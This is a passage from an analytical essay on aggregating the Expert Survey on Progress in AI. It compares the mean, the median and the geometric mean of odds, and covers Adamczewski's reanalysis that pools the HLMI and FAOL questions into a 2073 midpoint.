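The choice between the mean and the median of the curves matters more. If five respondents' curves give probabilities of 0%, 2%, 10%, 60% and 100% for some year, the mean is 34.4% and the median is 10%. The real answers can be nearly as skewed. Among people asked for the chance of FAOL within 50 years, the mean was 24.7% and the median was 10%. For HLMI within 40 years, the two were much closer, at 54.6% and 50%.

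The median overtakes the mean in later years. Some decades later, the same five curves might be at 5%, 50%, 90%, 100% and 100%, with a mean of 69% and a median of 90%. A few people who expect the event soon pull the mean above the median in the early years, and a few who expect it very late pull it below the median in the later years. The median curve therefore starts lower, rises faster and ends higher than the mean curve. Adamczewski finds this pattern for HLMI, FAOL and all four occupations in the survey.

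FAOL is the extreme case. In 2040 and 2060, most of the fitted curves are very low and a minority are high. By 2080 and 2100, there are two large clusters, one near 0% and one near 100%. Even in 2500, when most curves are close to 100%, a sizeable minority of lower curves keeps the mean well below the median.

Adamczewski chose the median because he found that it gives the same curve whether analysts take the middle probability for each year or the middle year for each probability. He believes this is a theorem but had no proof. With an odd number of respondents, the middle probability for a given year is at least 50% exactly when more than half of the respondents give a probability of at least 50% for that year. This is also exactly when the middle respondent's 50% year has arrived. The same holds for any other percentage. So the median curve reaches 50% in the year when the middle researcher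 expects even odds, which is what many readers wrongly take 2047 to be.

The mean makes sense if we assume that one of the five respondents above is right but can't tell which. The chance of the event is then the mean of their answers, 34.4%. On this view, high answers from a minority should affect the result because the minority may be right. The median, however, is 10% whether the top two answers are 60% and 100% or 11% and 12%.

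If the minority are careless or confused, it helps that the median ignores them. But the median is only robust when answers cluster around the middle. Suppose 51 of 100 respondents answer 95% and the other 49 answer 5%. If two people switch from 95% to 5%, the median falls from 95% to 5%, while the mean only moves from 50.9% to 49.1%. The FAOL answers for the end of this century are split in roughly this way, so a median for those years could depend on a small number of people.

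### Odds and extreme answers

Adamczewski also considers the geometric mean of odds, which he calls a prominent recommendation among the many proposed ways to pool probabilities. This method converts each person's probability p to odds, p / (1 − p), multiplies the n people's odds together, takes the nth root, and converts the result back to a probability.

The geometric mean of odds is appealing because it takes account of differences between small probabilities. If two forecasts are 1% and 10%, changing the 1% to 0.1% lowers their ordinary mean only from 5.5% to 5.05%, but lowers the geometric mean of odds from 3.2% to 1.0%. The geometric mean also handles new evidence consistently. If news doubles everyone's odds, the pooled odds double too. With the ordinary mean, the same news would raise the pooled odds for two people at 1% and 50% by a factor of only about 1.5.

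This works only if people mean their extreme answers literally. A single 0% makes the product zero, a single 100% makes it infinite, and having both makes it undefined. Many respondents typed exactly 0% or 100%. Even where they didn't, Adamczewski found that in nearly every year many fitted curves were indistinguishable from 0% or 100%.

Analysts can still use the rule if they cap extreme answers, for example by raising those below 1% to 1% and lowering those above 99% to 99%. The result then depends largely on the choice of cap. Three example answers of 0%, 10% and 50% have an ordinary mean of 20%.

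| Lowest probability allowed | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|
| 10% | 18.8% |
| 1% | 9.4% |
| 0.1% | 4.6% |

Adamczewski considers capping probabilities too subjective for a headline result, but he used it to see how the published method treats extreme opinions. For both HLMI and FAOL, the ordinary mean gave roughly the same result as the geometric mean of odds with probabilities capped at about 10% and 90%. He finds it odd to distrust extreme answers that much, because the survey asks half of its respondents for the years in which they would give 10% and 90%. It is less odd for a survey in which many people may have formed their opinions on the spot, because someone who types 0% for an event they have never thought about has probably not distinguished it from 2%.

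### A later date from the same answers

In his preferred analysis, Adamczewski uses the median and his own curves. He also treats HLMI and FAOL as two wordings of one question and pools the answers with equal weight.

| Forecast | 20% chance | 50% chance | 80% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI, survey's method | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| FAOL, survey's method | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| HLMI and FAOL pooled, Adamczewski's method | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

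(His table puts the FAOL midpoint at 2110, slightly earlier than the published 2116.)

The forecast moves 26 years later, from 2047 to 2073, because Adamczewski pools HLMI and FAOL, not because he uses the median instead of the mean. He says in a footnote that when he keeps the two apart, his method gives midpoints very similar to the published ones.

In the published curves, FAOL is at 20% in 2051 and HLMI is a little over 50%, so their average is about 36%. In 2110 FAOL is at 50% and HLMI is at 80%, so their average is 65%. Pooling the two questions but keeping the mean would therefore give a curve that reaches 50% between those years, probably in the 2070s.

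Using the median instead of the mean mostly changes the early and late dates in the forecast. With the mean, the pooled curve could not reach 80% before 2110, because neither of its two parts does, whereas Adamczewski's curve reaches 80% in 2103. The pooled mean would probably reach 20% in the late 2030s, about a decade before Adamczewski's curve does in 2048. The choice of rule therefore matters a great deal for estimating how likely HLMI is in the next ten years, but has little effect on the midpoint.

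Deciding whether to pool the two questions is harder. Adamczewski's best argument for pooling is based on how people use the survey. He looked at 20 articles citing the 2024 preprint and found seven that reported a date for HLMI or FAOL. Six gave only the HLMI date, and one gave both. In practice, publishing the two dates separately has meant that readers mostly hear about the earlier one. He also points out that the survey's authors already pool the fixed-years and fixed-probabilities answers, even though these also differ substantially.

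The pooled date of 2073 gives equal weight to two groups whose dates differ by about 70 years, and neither group gave a date near 2073. More than twice as many people answered the HLMI question as the FAOL question, so weighting by number of respondents would produce an earlier date. If the FAOL group misunderstood its question, that misunderstanding also affects the pooled date.

Grace and colleagues also asked respondents how far their own area of AI had come toward human-level performance since they started working in it, and extrapolated from that rate. The median projection was 19 years, closer to the 24 for HLMI than to the 93 for FAOL. Grace and colleagues acknowledge that this is weak evidence, because no particular number of areas has to reach human level before machines can do everything.

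Adamczewski has "moderate" confidence that pooling the questions is an improvement and "very low" confidence in the median. He is most confident about showing how much respondents disagree. In his pooled results, the middle half of respondents put the probability of full automation by 2048 anywhere from 1% to 60%. He would prefer that people not quote a single year, and suggests saying that experts think full automation is unlikely (20%) by 2048 and probable (80%) by 2103.

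AI Impacts' short announcement of Adamczewski's report, *Reanalyzing the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, credits the report with "several improvements". According to Adamczewski, AI Impacts also plans to use his code for later waves. But the 2025 journal paper by Grace and colleagues keeps the gamma curves and the mean, and does not list his report in its references. Keeping them is defensible, since the gamma curves do little harm and Adamczewski barely favors the median. It is less clear why the paper left out his plot of the range of opinion. The paper again shows a random selection of individual curves and a confidence interval for the mean. That interval is narrow because the sample is large, but a casual reader could mistake its narrowness for agreement among researchers.

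People have used the later dates to argue against short timelines. In one online discussion, a skeptic presented Adamczewski's results and offered to bet $10,000 that superintelligent AI would not arrive by the end of 2028. Some replies objected that a person who expects superintelligence to be a disaster has little use for the winnings, and that the bet's proposed definition was ambiguous. Another reply dismissed the experts because at least a quarter of them were apparently certain of full automation by 2103.

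That last criticism is only partly fair. The survey didn't ask anyone about 2103, and the latest year in the fixed-years questions was 2073. A respondent who gave 90% by 2050 may have a fitted curve close to 100% by 2103 without having claimed certainty. Others entered 100% for earlier years, and they do look overconfident.

The pooled median curve is poor evidence about 2028. In the early years, the median gives less weight than the other aggregation rules to people who expect AI soon, and the curve also includes the FAOL answers, which give later dates. The published HLMI forecast gives a 10% chance by 2027, which is still far below even odds, so the skeptic could have made much the same case without the reanalysis.

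### Whether events favor one rule

Another way to choose between the mean and the median is to check which gave more accurate forecasts. The survey's 39 narrower tasks suit this test well, because AI may already be able to do some that respondents expected to take decades.

The latest of these forecasts was for solving a long-standing open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem. According to the preprint by Grace and colleagues, the aggregate forecast reached 50% after 27 years, in 2050. On November 20, 2026, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, one of the Millennium Prize problems. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, reports that the proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics, and that independent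 mathematicians verified it the next day with several proof-checkers.

However, the survey's milestone requires more than AI solving a famous problem. The system must receive a list of problems and solve one "without more input from humans". MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) reports Alpöge's account that he steered the search, which began in a simpler mathematical setting, and that Claude contributed an important idea near the end. His steering counts as human input, so the proof doesn't meet the description. The milestone may still have been reached, because the question was whether a leading lab *could* build such a system within a year if it chose to.

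A related milestone, 22 years away in the aggregate forecast, requires AI to prove publishable theorems "routinely and autonomously" and to come up with the theorems itself. Proving the Riemann hypothesis would not meet this milestone, because Riemann came up with it in 1859.

If the first milestone does count as reached, both rules would have given it a low probability for 2026. The mean would probably have been higher, because the mean curve usually starts above the median curve. If the mean had given 5% and the median 1%, the mean would have done better. But so would any rule that assigns more probability to early dates, however badly it did on tasks that AI has yet to reach. A fair test would have to score those tasks too, using median curves for each task. Adamczewski's comparisons of the two rules cover only HLMI, FAOL and the four occupations.

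Even 39 scored tasks would provide far fewer than 39 independent tests, because faster-than-expected progress brings many milestones forward together. In Alexander's scoring of the 2022 wave, AI reached all nine completed milestones earlier than forecast, which would tend to favor the mean. In the 2016 wave, equal numbers of forecasts were too early and too late, so the same test might not favor either rule.
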